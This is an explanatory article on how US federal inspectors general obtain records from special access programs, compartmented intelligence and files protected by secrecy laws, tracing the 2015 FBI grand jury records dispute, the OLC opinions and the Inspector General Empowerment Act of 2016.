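# Inspector General Access to Special Access Programs and Compartmented Intelligence

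## What inspectors general do and how secret programs restrict access

An inspector general (IG) heads an office inside a US federal agency that audits and investigates the agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. This work depends on agency records such as contracts, emails, test results, and legal memos. Some of those records belong to programs that the government hides even from most of its employees with security clearances. The Defense Department calls these special access programs (SAPs), and the intelligence agencies have a counterpart called controlled access programs. An IG has a statutory right to agency records, but a separate set of rules governs who may have access to information about these programs.

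### The office and its powers

The inspector general (IG) model began in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in the 1970s. A House committee recommended putting all of the department's audit and investigation units under one official, who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*. Congress created that post, gave the new Department of Energy an IG in 1977, and extended the model to other agencies in the Inspector General Act of 1978.

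Under the Act, now part of title 5 of the U.S. Code, each office audits and investigates its agency's programs, works to prevent fraud and abuse, and keeps the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems and progress in fixing them. In a legal opinion, the Department of Justice (2015) said that its own IG investigates suspected crimes by employees and misconduct that may fall short of crime, conducts financial audits, and broadly reviews whether programs are lawful and well run. An IG recommends corrections but does not carry them out, because the Act bars agency heads from giving an IG responsibility for operating programs.

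The President appoints the IGs of the major departments with the Senate's consent and can remove them, but must give both houses of Congress written reasons at least 30 days ahead. Inside the agency, an IG works under the "general supervision" of only the agency head or, if the head delegates the task, the second-ranking officer. Neither official may stop the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena during one. However, the Attorney General and certain other agency heads have a separate power to prohibit inquiries on listed grounds such as national security.

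The Act also lets an IG hire staff, take sworn testimony, see the agency head promptly when necessary, and have timely access to all records available to the agency that relate to the programs under the IG's responsibility. An IG may also subpoena documents, and a federal district court can enforce the subpoena.

### Asking the inspected agency for its own records

An IG cannot subpoena documents from federal agencies. The U.S. Code requires the IG to use "procedures other than subpoenas", which in practice means requesting the documents. For example, the Defense Department's IG can subpoena a contractor's invoices and go to a judge if the contractor refuses, but has to request the same invoices if the department holds them.

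If the agency then refuses without good reason, the Act directs the IG to report the circumstances to the head of the agency. This is a problem built into the office, because the agency head runs the organization that refused the request and may have approved the refusal. The Department of Justice interprets the right of access as implying that the agency has a duty to hand over the records, but the section that creates the right does not give IGs a way to sue the agency. The IG's remaining option is to report to Congress.

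The IG also depends on the agency head for ordinary administration. The agency head provides the IG's office space and equipment and passes the IG's budget request to the President. The IG can attach comments to the request, and the President must forward any complaint that the proposed budget would substantially inhibit the IG's work. The IG has an even weaker claim to help from other agencies, which must provide it only as far as is practicable and only where their own regulations allow it.

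In August 2014, 47 inspectors general wrote to the leaders of two congressional oversight committees about difficulty getting records from their own agencies. They called the refusals "potentially serious challenges to the authority of every Inspector General" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Federal Inspectors General*, 2016). The letter gives only one side's view, but a complaint with 47 signatures is hard to attribute to a single bad relationship. In 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel interpreted the right of access narrowly, and in 2016 Congress rewrote the statute.

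All of this friction can occur without secrecy. Secrecy gives officials another reason to refuse access, since they can lose a clearance or a job for handing classified papers to an unauthorized person, even an auditor. A program manager who turns away an IG's staff may be hiding something or following the security rules, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

### Classification, clearance, need to know and reading in

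A person must satisfy several security rules to gain access, starting with those for the classification level. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines three levels by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage. The order also forbids officials to classify anything to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to save an agency from embarrassment. IGs look for these problems, so they have a reason beyond checking the accounts to read classified files.

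A clearance is the government's finding that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level. The agency head or a designee makes the finding, and the person signs a nondisclosure agreement. The clearance does not determine which documents that person may read.

Secret programs restrict access by requiring a need to know. President Obama defined this as a determination, made within the executive branch, that someone requires specific classified information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An inspector general's audit is plainly such a function, so an auditor should meet the test easily, but an official still has to make the determination. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), that official can be the program's own manager for the more closely held special access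 programs.

These conditions are enough for ordinary classified information. Restricted programs also require formal admission, called reading in. Program officials approve the person, who then signs an additional nondisclosure agreement specific to the program and is added to a list of those admitted.

Suppose an auditor with a Top Secret clearance wants to know whether a contractor overcharged for a reconnaissance satellite. The launch invoices are Secret, and she can see them once an official agrees that she needs them. The camera invoices are Top Secret, but they are in a separate compartment of intelligence, and she is not on its access list. The government trusts her with Top Secret material in general, but nobody has yet decided that she may see these invoices. She first needs approval for compartmented intelligence in general, then admission to the control system (the top-level category)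 that covers this kind of satellite, and then admission to the camera's own compartment.

### Special access programs

The order defines a SAP as a program that covers a specific class of classified information and imposes safeguards and access limits beyond those normal at the same classification level. A SAP is therefore not a classification level above Top Secret. The Defense Department requires a Secret or Top Secret clearance, depending on the program.

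Only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretaries of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy, and their principal deputies may create a SAP, unless the President authorizes someone else. They may create one only if a statute requires it, or if they find that the threat to specific information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access would not protect it. The order requires them to keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum", to keep the number of people with access to each program reasonably small, and to review every program annually.

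The order gives one outside inspector access to SAPs, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which is the National Archives unit that oversees the classification system. An agency head can limit that access to the director and one employee, or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programs. The order's section on SAPs has no matching provision for IGs, so their claim to access must rest on the Inspector General Act and each department's own rules. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) does allow for oversight as a reason for access, requiring that a candidate be someone who will contribute to a program's "execution or oversight".

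Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code sets out what the Defense Department must tell Congress about its SAPs. The department may not start one until it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees and 30 days have passed. The section also required annual reports with each program's description, milestones and costs, and a justification for each new program. A note in the Code lists these reports among requirements that ended on December 31, 2021. The Secretary of Defense can waive the requirement to include certain information in a report, case by case, after determining that including it would harm national security, and give that information only to the chair and ranking minority member of each committee.

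That waiver accounts for one of the three labels that the department puts on its SAPs:

| Type | Who may know that it exists | Who in Congress has access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledged | Anyone; the technologies and other details stay classified | Members of the defense committees, plus the intelligence committees for intelligence-related programs |
| Unacknowledged | Only people with authorization | The same members |
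| Waived (always unacknowledged as well) | Only people with authorization | The chair, ranking member, staff directors and one security manager of each committee, unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves others |

The distinction between acknowledged and unacknowledged programs is important for an IG. An auditor who has not been admitted to an acknowledged SAP can still name it in a request, but people inside an unacknowledged SAP may not confirm to that auditor that it exists. Fewer members of Congress and staff are told about a waived SAP, so fewer could prompt an IG to look into it.

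### Compartmented intelligence and controlled access programs

The satellite camera in the example belongs to a parallel system. Compartmented intelligence (officially "sensitive compartmented information") is classified intelligence that concerns or is derived from sources, methods or analytical processes, and that agencies must keep within formal access systems set up by the Director of National Intelligence. Controlled access programs make up those systems.

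Controlled access programs have up to three layers, according to the current edition of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Controlled Access Programs*. The top layer is a control system, such as Special Intelligence, Talent Keyhole or the Human Intelligence Control System. Compartments come under it, and sub-compartments under those. Each layer counts as a controlled access program in its own right. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) describes most of these programs as divisions of Top Secret intelligence and adds that many of their names are unclassified. Other programs are unacknowledged. A few controlled access programs, such as ones that run at the Secret level, fall outside compartmented intelligence.

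In law, a controlled access program is a SAP. It rests on the same section of Obama's order and needs the same kind of finding. The practical difference is who controls it. Only the Director of National Intelligence or the principal deputy can establish a controlled access program, and only to protect intelligence sources, methods and activities. Authority to set up military operational, strategic or tactical programs belongs to the Secretary of Defense, not the Director. Each side has its own central office and database of who has access to what. A 2022 law requires reports on controlled access programs to the intelligence and appropriations committees and to congressional leaders, as well as briefings at least twice a year.

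The term "compartment" can be confusing because the Defense Department also sorts its SAPs into "compartments", under broad groupings that it calls umbrellas. The two systems grant access differently. A person with access to a Defense Department SAP also gets access to the programs beneath it unless the director of the department's SAP central office makes an exception. For the intelligence agencies, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence stated in its 2015 directive that access to a control system did not automatically include the compartments below it. The current directive omits that sentence but still requires the case for each program to include a defined access list. An IG's office with access at the top of a Defense Department umbrella may therefore need to make few further requests, while the same office could have to make a new request at each layer of an intelligence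 program.

Some secret programs belong to neither system. Covert action comes under the National Security Council. Parts of the government with no reporting statute of their own are subject to a catch-all rule in the U.S. Code, which bars them from starting a program until 30 days after congressional leaders receive notice of it.

### Legal right, admission and knowledge

Whether an IG can inspect a secret program comes down to three questions, and the answers can differ.

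The Inspector General Act gives an IG a legal right to records available to the IG's own agency. The Defense Department's IG therefore has a right to the department's file on a satellite, but has to ask for help to get a file that only the CIA holds, under the Act's weaker rule for other agencies.

The Act grants access to "each Inspector General", but programs read people in individually. An IG's office can therefore have a legal right to a file but nobody who is allowed to open it. A program may also admit the IG but not the auditors who would do the work. Even auditors who have been read in can face a claim that another statute protects a particular document.

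An IG may not know that a program exists. Complete lists exist, at least on the intelligence side, where the Director's central office keeps a registry of every control system, compartment and sub-compartment. The directive that sets up the registry provides for briefings to Congress and for requests from the Information Security Oversight Office and the National Security Council, but it does not mention IGs. This gap is harder to notice than the others because an IG who has never heard of a program makes no request, and so never receives a refusal that the IG could report to the agency head and to Congress.

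## The 2015 dispute over grand jury, wiretap and credit records

In 2010 the FBI began to argue that statutes other than the Inspector General Act barred the Justice Department's IG from seeing certain documents. These documents ("the protected material") contained wiretapped conversations, consumer credit information, and evidence from grand juries, the panels of citizens that meet in secret to decide whether to bring criminal charges. In 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose legal opinions the executive branch treats as binding, accepted part of the FBI's argument. The dispute did not involve special access programs, but it depended on the meaning of "all records" in the Inspector General Act. Those words apply to every IG, and many agencies hold records under their own secrecy laws.

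### How the refusals began

Michael Horowitz, who became the Justice Department's IG in 2012, told the House Judiciary Committee that the FBI and some other parts of the department had, since 2010, refused his office's requests for grand jury, wiretap and credit information in their files. His testimony, printed in the committee's *Access to Justice?* (2014), said the office had regularly received grand jury material until then, partly on the ground that it employed government attorneys. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on "'All' Means 'All'"* (2015) listed earlier reviews that had relied on such records, including those of the President's Surveillance Program and the firing of U.S. attorneys. Brian, who directed the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), knew of no evidence that the office had handled such records irresponsibly.

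The dispute began in August 2010, when the IG's office was reviewing the use of material witness warrants, which let the government detain a person whose testimony it needs. The review followed allegations that the FBI had used these warrants to hold suspects. The office asked several parts of the department, including the FBI, for grand jury records and files on the warrants. According to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley and Representative John Conyers that the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2014) published, the FBI refused on the ground that grand jury secrecy overrides the Inspector General Act, while the other parts apparently complied.

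The FBI withheld some of those grand jury records even though prosecutors had approved the IG's access to them. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) told OLC this in a 2011 letter, which it later forwarded to Congress (CIGIE 2015). The council doubted that the FBI had any authority to control the records, and objected that the FBI seemed to be screening files for relevance before handing them over. As far as Horowitz could learn from his predecessors, no part of the department had claimed a right to do that before 2010.

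Besides the three kinds of record that OLC later considered, FBI lawyers' memos cited restrictions on tax, medical and foreign intelligence surveillance information, the identities of human sources, and anything covered by a nondisclosure agreement, a memorandum of understanding or a court order, as Brian reported. A nondisclosure agreement is not a statute, and everyone who enters a restricted program signs one. If OLC had accepted the argument about these agreements, agencies could have used it to keep IGs from seeing many classified files.

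The objections delayed the material witness review and two others. One concerned national security letters, the FBI's written demands for records in counterterrorism and intelligence cases. The other concerned Operation Fast and Furious, a firearms-trafficking investigation by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. emptywheel's *The DOJ Inspector General's Difficulties Getting Grand Jury Information* (2014), a post on a national security blog, quotes Horowitz telling senators that the disputed Fast and Furious records were "directly relevant" to that review.

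The time the reviews lost is hard to measure. In a September 2014 statement posted by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG, 2025), Horowitz blamed the FBI's objections for "significant delays" in the material witness review. The office had published its report on that review the week before, about four years after the refused request, but some of that time went to the review itself. In remarks quoted by emptywheel, Horowitz made a more serious complaint about another delayed review, saying that the dispute had "affected our confidence in the completeness of our review".

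The Department of Justice (2015) gave a different account in a statement for a Senate hearing in August 2015. It said it knew of no case in which the IG's office had asked for protected material and not received it, and that such material made up a very small part of what the office requested. Over the previous year, the FBI had produced nearly 400,000 pages and 136,000 e-mails in response to 118 requests. Both accounts can be true, because the FBI refused, the department's leaders overruled it, and the records arrived late. The small share of protected material is also less reassuring because FBI staff had to go through the rest to find it.

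### Permission from the department's leaders

When the FBI objected, Attorney General Eric Holder or Deputy Attorney General James Cole would formally find that the particular review assisted him and, on that basis, permit the IG to see the records. They promised to do the same in future. Horowitz appreciated the commitment but objected that Congress had already granted the access, that an IG should not need permission from the people he inspects, and that later leaders might be less willing to give it. He also complained that the Office of Professional Responsibility, an internal misconduct unit without an IG's statutory independence, received the same kinds of material without objection.

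The department had asked OLC for a formal opinion in 2011 but withdrew the request in 2012. Cole made a new request in May 2014. While OLC worked on the opinion, Congress tried to settle the matter with a rider to the appropriations act for fiscal year 2015. The rider, section 218, barred the department from using its funds to deny the IG timely access to records, with one awkwardly worded exception. It also required the IG to report any violation to the appropriations committees within five days.

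The rider had some effect. The Drug Enforcement Administration soon released contested records on its confidential sources and its use of administrative subpoenas, as Brian noted. The FBI, however, kept screening records. In one matter, the IG's office set a final deadline of February 13, 2015. The DOJ OIG (2015) told Congress that the FBI reported the day before that it would miss the deadline because it was still checking e-mails for grand jury, wiretap and credit information. The FBI estimated it needed another week or two but would not commit to a date. By August it had fully answered three of the four requests that the IG had reported under the rider, and it still had 1,325 e-mail attachments to process for the fourth.

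On April 23, 2015, Sally Yates, Cole's successor, issued a department-wide memo with an interim procedure that let the heads of the department's components give protected material to the IG's office for "qualifying" investigations and reviews. Its stated aim was for the office to promptly receive whatever it believed it needed, as far as the secrecy laws allowed. In a letter to Horowitz the same day, which OLC later quoted, Yates wrote that IG reports had historically given the department's leaders "critical advice, information, and insights" for their supervisory work. That supervisory role was probably the procedure's legal basis, because if an IG's review helps the leaders supervise law enforcement, sharing wiretap or grand jury material with the IG can itself count as serving a law enforcement purpose.

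### What OLC allowed and what it left out

OLC completed its opinion on July 20, 2015, and published it three days later. OLC first examined the exceptions in the secrecy laws, because those laws could conflict with the Inspector General Act only where no exception applied. It concluded that officials could lawfully give the IG protected material in "most, but not all" of the circumstances in which the IG might request it.

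| Law | Secrecy rule | Exception that OLC found | IG work left outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title III (wiretaps) | Officers may not disclose the contents of intercepted communications | Any investigative or law enforcement officer may disclose them for IG investigations of crime, or IG reviews of how the department prevents, investigates or prosecutes crime | Reviews of civil litigation, routine financial audits, reviews of record-keeping |
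| Rule 6(e) (grand juries) | Government attorneys and certain others may not disclose matters before a grand jury | A prosecutor may disclose them on deciding that the IG's work could help that prosecutor enforce federal criminal law, which for the department's leaders includes supervision | Routine financial audits, reviews mainly about civil enforcement or recovering money |
| Section 626 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act | The FBI may not pass on credit information that it obtained with a national security letter | The FBI may disclose it for IG reviews of how the department approves or conducts foreign counterintelligence investigations | Routine financial audits of the FBI units involved, and other loosely connected reviews |

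Title III lets one investigative or law enforcement officer share wiretap contents with another when this is appropriate to the "official duties" of either. The IG's office argued that every IG review meets this test, because officials have a duty to cooperate with the IG and the IG has a duty to investigate. OLC agreed that the IG's agents are investigative officers, but it followed its own 2000 opinion, which had limited "official duties" to law enforcement. It interpreted law enforcement broadly, to include setting policy for wiretaps and prosecutions and reviewing those activities to help Justice Department leaders supervise them. It also included investigations of employee misconduct that have a reasonable prospect of uncovering a crime.

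Grand jury material was harder for the IG to obtain. OLC treated Rule 6(e), which governs grand jury secrecy, as a statute because Congress itself enacted it in 1977. The rule's simplest exception allows disclosure to an "attorney for the government" for use in that attorney's duties. In 1984 OLC had advised that lawyers in the Office of Professional Responsibility could probably use this exception, but in 2015 it decided that the IG's lawyers could not. OLC reasoned that an attorney for the government must at least be capable of conducting prosecutions, and that the Inspector General Act forbids the Attorney General to give an IG the department's operating work. A provision that protects the IG's independence therefore kept the IG's lawyers from using an exception that was probably open to less independent lawyers in the department. A federal judge in Oklahoma had ruled the other way in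 one-page orders in 1998 and 1999, but OLC declined to follow them because they did not analyze the definition of "attorney for the government".

OLC relied instead on an exception for government personnel whose help a prosecutor "considers necessary" in enforcing federal criminal law, and it read "necessary" to mean merely useful. This exception involves more steps, because a prosecutor has to make an individual judgment, warn the recipients of their duty of secrecy, and give their names to the court that convened the grand jury.

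The IG's office argued that giving it credit records was not an outside disclosure, because it belongs to the same department as the FBI. OLC answered that the statute restricts disclosure outside the FBI, even within the Justice Department. However, the statute lets the FBI share the information with other agencies when necessary for "the approval or conduct of a foreign counterintelligence investigation". OLC read this exception to cover the supervision of such investigations in general, and therefore IG reviews that inform the supervisors.

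OLC agreed with the FBI that secrecy laws can limit an IG's access, but its opinion gives little support to what the FBI had done in the three reviews behind the request (material witnesses, national security letters, and Fast and Furious). OLC noted that all three qualified for access to wiretap material. Brian was therefore only partly right when she told the Senate that OLC had found the FBI correct to limit or delay access.

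The excluded audits matter because auditors often find fraud through routine checks. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a contractor billed the FBI for transcribing wiretaps that never took place. She would have to compare the invoices with the transcripts. Title III permits the disclosure if she already suspects fraud, because she is then investigating a crime, but it probably does not if she is making a routine check. The exclusion could therefore keep her from the records that would have given her grounds for suspicion.

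### Why "all records" did not override the secrecy laws

For the excluded work, OLC had to decide whether section 6(a)(1) of the Inspector General Act, the basis for the IG's right to "all records," overrode the laws restricting access to grand jury, wiretap and credit records. OLC applied two principles of interpretation, both of which weigh against a general right of access.

Under the clear-indication rule, a law does not override strict privacy protections unless Congress plainly expressed that intention. The Supreme Court applied this rule to grand juries in *Illinois v. Abbott & Associates* (1983), where it refused to infer that an antitrust law had opened grand jury files to state attorneys general. In 1997, OLC concluded that grand jury secrecy applied despite a law giving the Director of Central Intelligence access to "all intelligence related to the national security." Under the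 other principle, a specific law normally prevails over a general one, whichever came first. The secrecy laws cover narrow classes of information and specify who may receive them and why, while section 6(a)(1) covers everything in the agency.

OLC found no clear indication in the Act that it overrode the secrecy laws. The Act did not mention those laws or contain a phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law". OLC also found evidence in the legislative history that Congress did not intend to override them. The Senate committee's 1978 report described the right of access as a broad mandate but "subject, of course, to the provisions of other statutes, such as the Privacy Act". The House had passed a version that would have exempted IGs from some of the Privacy Act's limits, but the Senate removed that provision. OLC noted that the House would have had no reason to write it if section 6(a)(1)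 already overrode every other law.

The remaining issue was the section 218 rider, which allowed the department to withhold records only under "an express limitation of section 6(a)" of the Inspector General Act. Taken literally, this covers only limits that appear in section 6(a) or mention it. OLC rejected the literal reading, and the IG's office did not defend it, because it would have implicitly canceled the Attorney General's power, in another part of the Act, to prohibit certain inquiries. The IG's office understood the phrase to mean any limit aimed expressly at IG access. That would have preserved the Attorney General's power but stopped the department from withholding records under the secrecy laws. OLC instead counted any explicit secrecy law that, properly interpreted, restricts the access section 6(a) grants.

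OLC acknowledged that the IG's interpretation was plausible and fit the events around the rider's passage. But courts presume very strongly that a spending law does not amend other laws, and OLC concluded that only unambiguous wording could overcome that presumption.

### How well the replies hold up

In a statement from the DOJ OIG (2015), Horowitz responded that "Congress meant what it said" when it authorized IGs to see "all" the documents they need. This is a natural reading of the Act, but under the clear-indication rule a broad word such as "all" is not enough. A better objection is that OLC's authority for the rule varied among the three kinds of record. For grand jury records, OLC had Supreme Court decisions. For wiretap records, it relied mainly on its own earlier opinions. It had never before considered the rule for section 626, which covers credit records, and it extended the rule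 to them by analogy.

The IG's strongest textual argument compares two parts of section 6. When an IG asks a different agency for help, the Act makes that agency's duty subject to "any existing statutory restriction". The IG's right to records of the IG's own agency had no such condition, which suggests that Congress chose to leave it out. OLC called the argument plausible and conceded that "in a different interpretive context, it might prevail". It answered that an inference is not a clear statement, and that Congress may have mentioned statutes in the provision on other agencies only because it was listing other limits there. The second answer is somewhat strained, and OLC's position depends mostly on the first.

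OLC also read the provision requiring an IG to report when an agency has "unreasonably refused" information as suggesting that some refusals are reasonable. The council had rejected this interpretation in its 2011 letter, arguing that the provision simply lets an IG ignore trivial refusals and report the important ones. The council's reading is at least as natural, particularly because the Act lets the IG judge what is unreasonable. OLC acknowledged that other readings were possible and used the provision only to show that the Act was unclear.

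Conyers, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, had voted for the original Act. At the 2014 hearing he called the FBI's analysis "wholly unpersuasive" and quoted the House report on the bill, which stated that each IG "is to have access to all records, documents, et cetera" relating to the agency's programs. Unlike the Senate report, however, the quoted passage repeats the statute's broad language without addressing a conflict with another law. A legislator's statement 36 years later is also weak evidence of what Congress intended.

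The Senate report supports OLC less than it first appears to. Its example was the Privacy Act, which the committee said would cause little difficulty because an exemption for sharing within an agency would make "all information within the agency" available to the IG. That law would therefore not keep an agency's files from its own IG. The report also warned IGs to obey Rule 6(e), which prohibits disclosing grand jury information "even to Congress". This warning makes sense only if IGs would have such information, although on OLC's reading they usually would.

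The objectors have a better case on the rider. Horowitz's office pointed out that Congress passed section 218 "to improve OIG access" after the department had failed to produce records. OLC replied that the rider still had an effect under its interpretation, since it required timely disclosure and exposed officials to penalties for misusing funds. But OLC conceded that this would not expand the range of records open to the IG, which was the subject of the dispute. OLC's conclusion is a defensible application of the presumption about spending laws, but it does not convincingly explain what the drafters were trying to do.

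OLC's answer was reasonable for grand jury records and more open to dispute for wiretap and credit records. Someone who gave less weight to the clear-indication rule could have decided for the IG on the same materials.

### The objection that the department decides

Horowitz and the council also objected that, under the opinion, Justice Department employees decide whether a review qualifies for protected material. This objection does not depend on which reading of section 6(a)(1) is correct. The council wrote that asking agency staff for permission turns the principle of independent oversight "on its head". This would be a problem even if the department approved every request, because an IG who needs its approval has a reason to avoid offending it.

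OLC wrote that its role was not to decide what access the IG should receive "as a matter of policy", but to reconcile the statutes. This is a proper division of labor, and it means that critics who attacked the opinion as bad for oversight were in effect making a case to Congress. But OLC is part of the department, so the inspected agency decided the legal question as well as the individual requests, and the IG could not appeal to a court.

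The department denied that its leaders would act as gatekeepers. The Department of Justice's *Updated Procedures Regarding Document Requests from the Office of the Inspector General* (2015), a July 27 memo from Yates, replaced the April procedure. Any investigative or law enforcement officer could give the IG wiretap material directly for a qualifying review, and any FBI employee could do the same with credit records. The FBI was to work with the IG's office to assess whether a review qualified for credit records, and to consult the Deputy Attorney General's office only if the two could not agree. Grand jury material required a decision by a prosecutor, who could be anyone from an assistant U.S. attorney to Yates herself. The department argued that this treated the IG like the FBI, which also needs a prosecutor's approval.

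The comparison with the FBI is imperfect because FBI agents usually request grand jury evidence to help the prosecutor with a case, while the IG may request it to examine how prosecutors behaved. The department also told the Senate that the prosecutor makes an "objective determination" about the nature of the IG's investigation, but OLC's opinion gives the prosecutor more freedom than that. The prosecutor has "broad leeway" and must judge independently whether the IG's work could help. In a footnote, OLC declined to consider whether the department could lawfully withhold material that the secrecy laws permit it to disclose. Disclosure was thus lawful in most cases, but the opinion did not settle whether it was always required in those cases.

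Charles Tiefer, a former lawyer for the House of Representatives, told POGO that the department could now withhold evidence of abuses that called for disciplinary or civil remedies. He was largely right about civil matters but overstated the limits on disciplinary ones, because the opinion allows disclosure for misconduct investigations that might uncover crimes and for reviews of law enforcement programs. Tiefer also warned that prosecutors could make documents secret by issuing a grand jury subpoena for them, a tactic the opinion does not address.

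Horowitz told the Senate hearing in August 2015 that his office had just received redacted records in its review of the FBI's use of the bulk telephone records law, according to The Intercept's *Justice Department Watchdog Fears Redaction Creep Will Obstruct Oversight* (2015). The timing alone does not show that the opinion was the cause. There is better evidence of its influence at the Internal Revenue Service. Brian testified that the agency's commissioner cited the opinion when he refused a request from the Treasury Department's IG for tax administration about search and seizure warrants. Brian also blamed the opinion for a refusal at the Commerce Department that kept its IG from finishing an audit. The council, however, listed the Commerce case among problems that existed "even absent this opinion" and traced it to guidance that Commerce's lawyers said had come from OLC. OLC had expressly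 taken no position on secrecy laws other than the three before it, but other agencies' lawyers made the same argument about their own secrecy laws.

### The 2016 rider and OLC's second opinion

The council asked Congress for a law exempting IGs from any restriction on access that did not expressly apply to them. Congress enacted nearly that rule in section 540 of the appropriations act for fiscal year 2016, which became law on December 18, 2015. The rider covered every IG funded by that act. It barred agencies from using the act's money to deny an IG timely access to records "under any provision of law", unless the provision expressly refers to the IG and expressly limits the IG's right of access.

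Yates's office asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) in March 2016 whether this changed the answer, and OLC replied on April 27 that it did. *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) concluded that for the rest of the fiscal year the department "may (and must) disregard" the limits in Title III, Rule 6(e) and section 626 when disclosing material to its IG. OLC reasoned that a ban on spending amounted to a ban on withholding because any refusal would use paid staff time, or at least some paper and electricity. Officials who violated the ban also risked administrative penalties, and criminal ones if the violation was knowing and willful.

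OLC did not abandon its demand for a clear statement. It held that section 540 met the demand where section 218 had failed, for reasons that follow from the wording:

- **One plausible meaning.** "An express limitation of section 6(a)" could include the secrecy laws. A provision that "expressly refers to the Inspector General" cannot include Rule 6(e) or section 626, which do not mention IGs. Title III mentions them only to require that agency heads notify the IG when they decide not to discipline someone for a violation.
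- **Conflicts with other laws.** By writing "under any provision of law", Congress showed that it had other secrecy laws in mind and meant to override them. OLC had previously accepted similar phrases, such as "notwithstanding any other law", as sufficient in some circumstances.
- **A single exception.** Naming one kind of law that still permits withholding implies that no others do. The Attorney General's prohibition power fits within the exception, so OLC could apply the rider as written without repealing part of the Inspector General Act by accident.

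The second opinion covered only the same three secrecy laws and the Justice Department's own IG. The rider also required IGs to obey any secrecy rules attached to what they received, so an IG who obtained grand jury testimony could publish it only as those rules allowed. OLC did not consider what would happen to material the IG already held once the fiscal year ended on September 30, 2016. Its 2015 interpretation of the Inspector General Act also remained in place, and would apply again whenever the rider lapsed, until Congress added similar wording to the Act later in 2016.

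## What the 2016 Act guarantees and what agency heads can still block

The *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* became law on December 16 of that year and made the rider's rule permanent. Section 5 rewrote the IG's right of access so that secrecy laws like the three in the Justice Department dispute would no longer override it. Section 6, however, expanded the power of certain department heads to stop an IG's work. They can now block access to a single record without stopping the rest of the investigation.

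### The access clauses

The 2016 Act still covers "all records" available to the IG's agency but strengthens the IG's right to see them. These provisions are now in section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code.

The 2016 Act gives inspectors general a right to "timely access". The word "timely" addresses the main problem with the FBI's objections, which had mostly caused delays rather than final refusals. An agency that hands over everything a year late may now be violating the statute. However, Congress set a deadline in days only for grand jury material, so an agency that spends six weeks checking e-mails can argue that six weeks is timely.

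IGs have this access "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had looked for such a phrase in 2015 and found none. Because of the phrase, the wiretap and credit reporting laws no longer limit what the Justice Department may give its IG. Other agencies' secrecy laws, including any that the drafters never considered, no longer limit what those agencies may give their IGs. OLC later added an editor's note to its 2015 opinion that quotes the new text and refers readers to its opinion on the rider, which had analyzed similar wording.

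The one exception is for a "provision of law enacted by Congress that expressly" refers to the IG and limits the IG's right of access. A statute that keeps information secret from everyone does not qualify unless it mentions the IG. Department regulations, nondisclosure agreements and executive orders, including Obama's order on classified information, do not qualify either, because Congress did not enact them. The FBI lawyers who cited nondisclosure agreements and memoranda of understanding would have no argument under this text.

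One qualifying law covers tax returns. The Treasury Department has a separate IG for tax administration, and the U.S. Code gives that IG access to returns "only in accordance with" the tax code's confidentiality section and the IG statute. This provision qualifies because Congress enacted it, and it names the IG and limits what the IG may see. Department heads' prohibition powers also meet the test, and they cover much more.

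The override applies only to records available to the IG's own agency. The Act did not change the weaker rule for requests to other agencies, so the 2015 problem remains for those requests. If the Homeland Security Department's IG needs wiretap transcripts that only the FBI holds, the wiretap law still limits what the FBI can hand over.

In a 2014 statement, Horowitz argued that IGs must have "complete, timely, and unfiltered access" to agency records, which is somewhat more than Congress wrote into the Act. The Act contains "all" and "timely" but no equivalent of "unfiltered". It does not expressly forbid agency staff to review files before releasing them, as the FBI did. Nor does it specify whether an IG may log in to a database or must accept an extract that the agency prepares. An IG can reasonably argue that access to all records means the records themselves, not someone else's selection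 from them, but the text leaves this open to dispute.

The Act is also weaker than the rider in that section 5 has no penalties for officials who refuse access. The Act relies instead on reports to Congress. Section 4 required each IG's semiannual report to describe incidents in which the agency had "restricted or significantly delayed access to information", and the agency's justification.

In December 2022, Congress required an IG to notify the appropriate congressional committees if the IG still lacks the information 30 days after reporting a refusal to the agency head. This duty is easy to miss because the U.S. Code puts it in a note below section 406. Four days after adding the duty, Congress reenacted the whole IG statute using a 2021 text that did not include it.

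The Act gives IGs greater access but does not authorize them to publish information that another law bars from disclosure. An IG may therefore see a classified file and still be unable to tell the public what is in it.

### The procedure for grand jury material

Congress made a separate rule for grand jury material. For every IG except the Justice Department's, the Attorney General decides each request:

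1. The IG asks the head of the IG's own agency, who must immediately notify the Attorney General.
2. The Attorney General has 15 days from receiving the request to grant or deny it, and must immediately tell the agency head the result.
3. The agency head informs the IG, who may send comments on the decision to congressional committees.
4. After a denial, the Attorney General has 30 days from notifying the agency head to report the denial and the reason for it to Congress. The report goes to the judiciary and intelligence committees of both houses, the Senate's homeland security committee, the House's oversight committee, and other appropriate committees.

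The Attorney General "shall grant the request" unless access would be likely to do one of the following:

- interfere with an ongoing criminal investigation or prosecution
- interfere with an undercover operation
- reveal the identity of a confidential source, including a protected witness
- pose a serious threat to national security
- significantly impair the trade or economic interests of the United States

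These grounds shift the burden of justification to the Attorney General, who under the new procedure must find a likely harm to block an IG. A routine audit of a closed case may well cause none. Under OLC's 2015 opinion, the Justice Department's IG depended on a prosecutor finding the IG's work useful.

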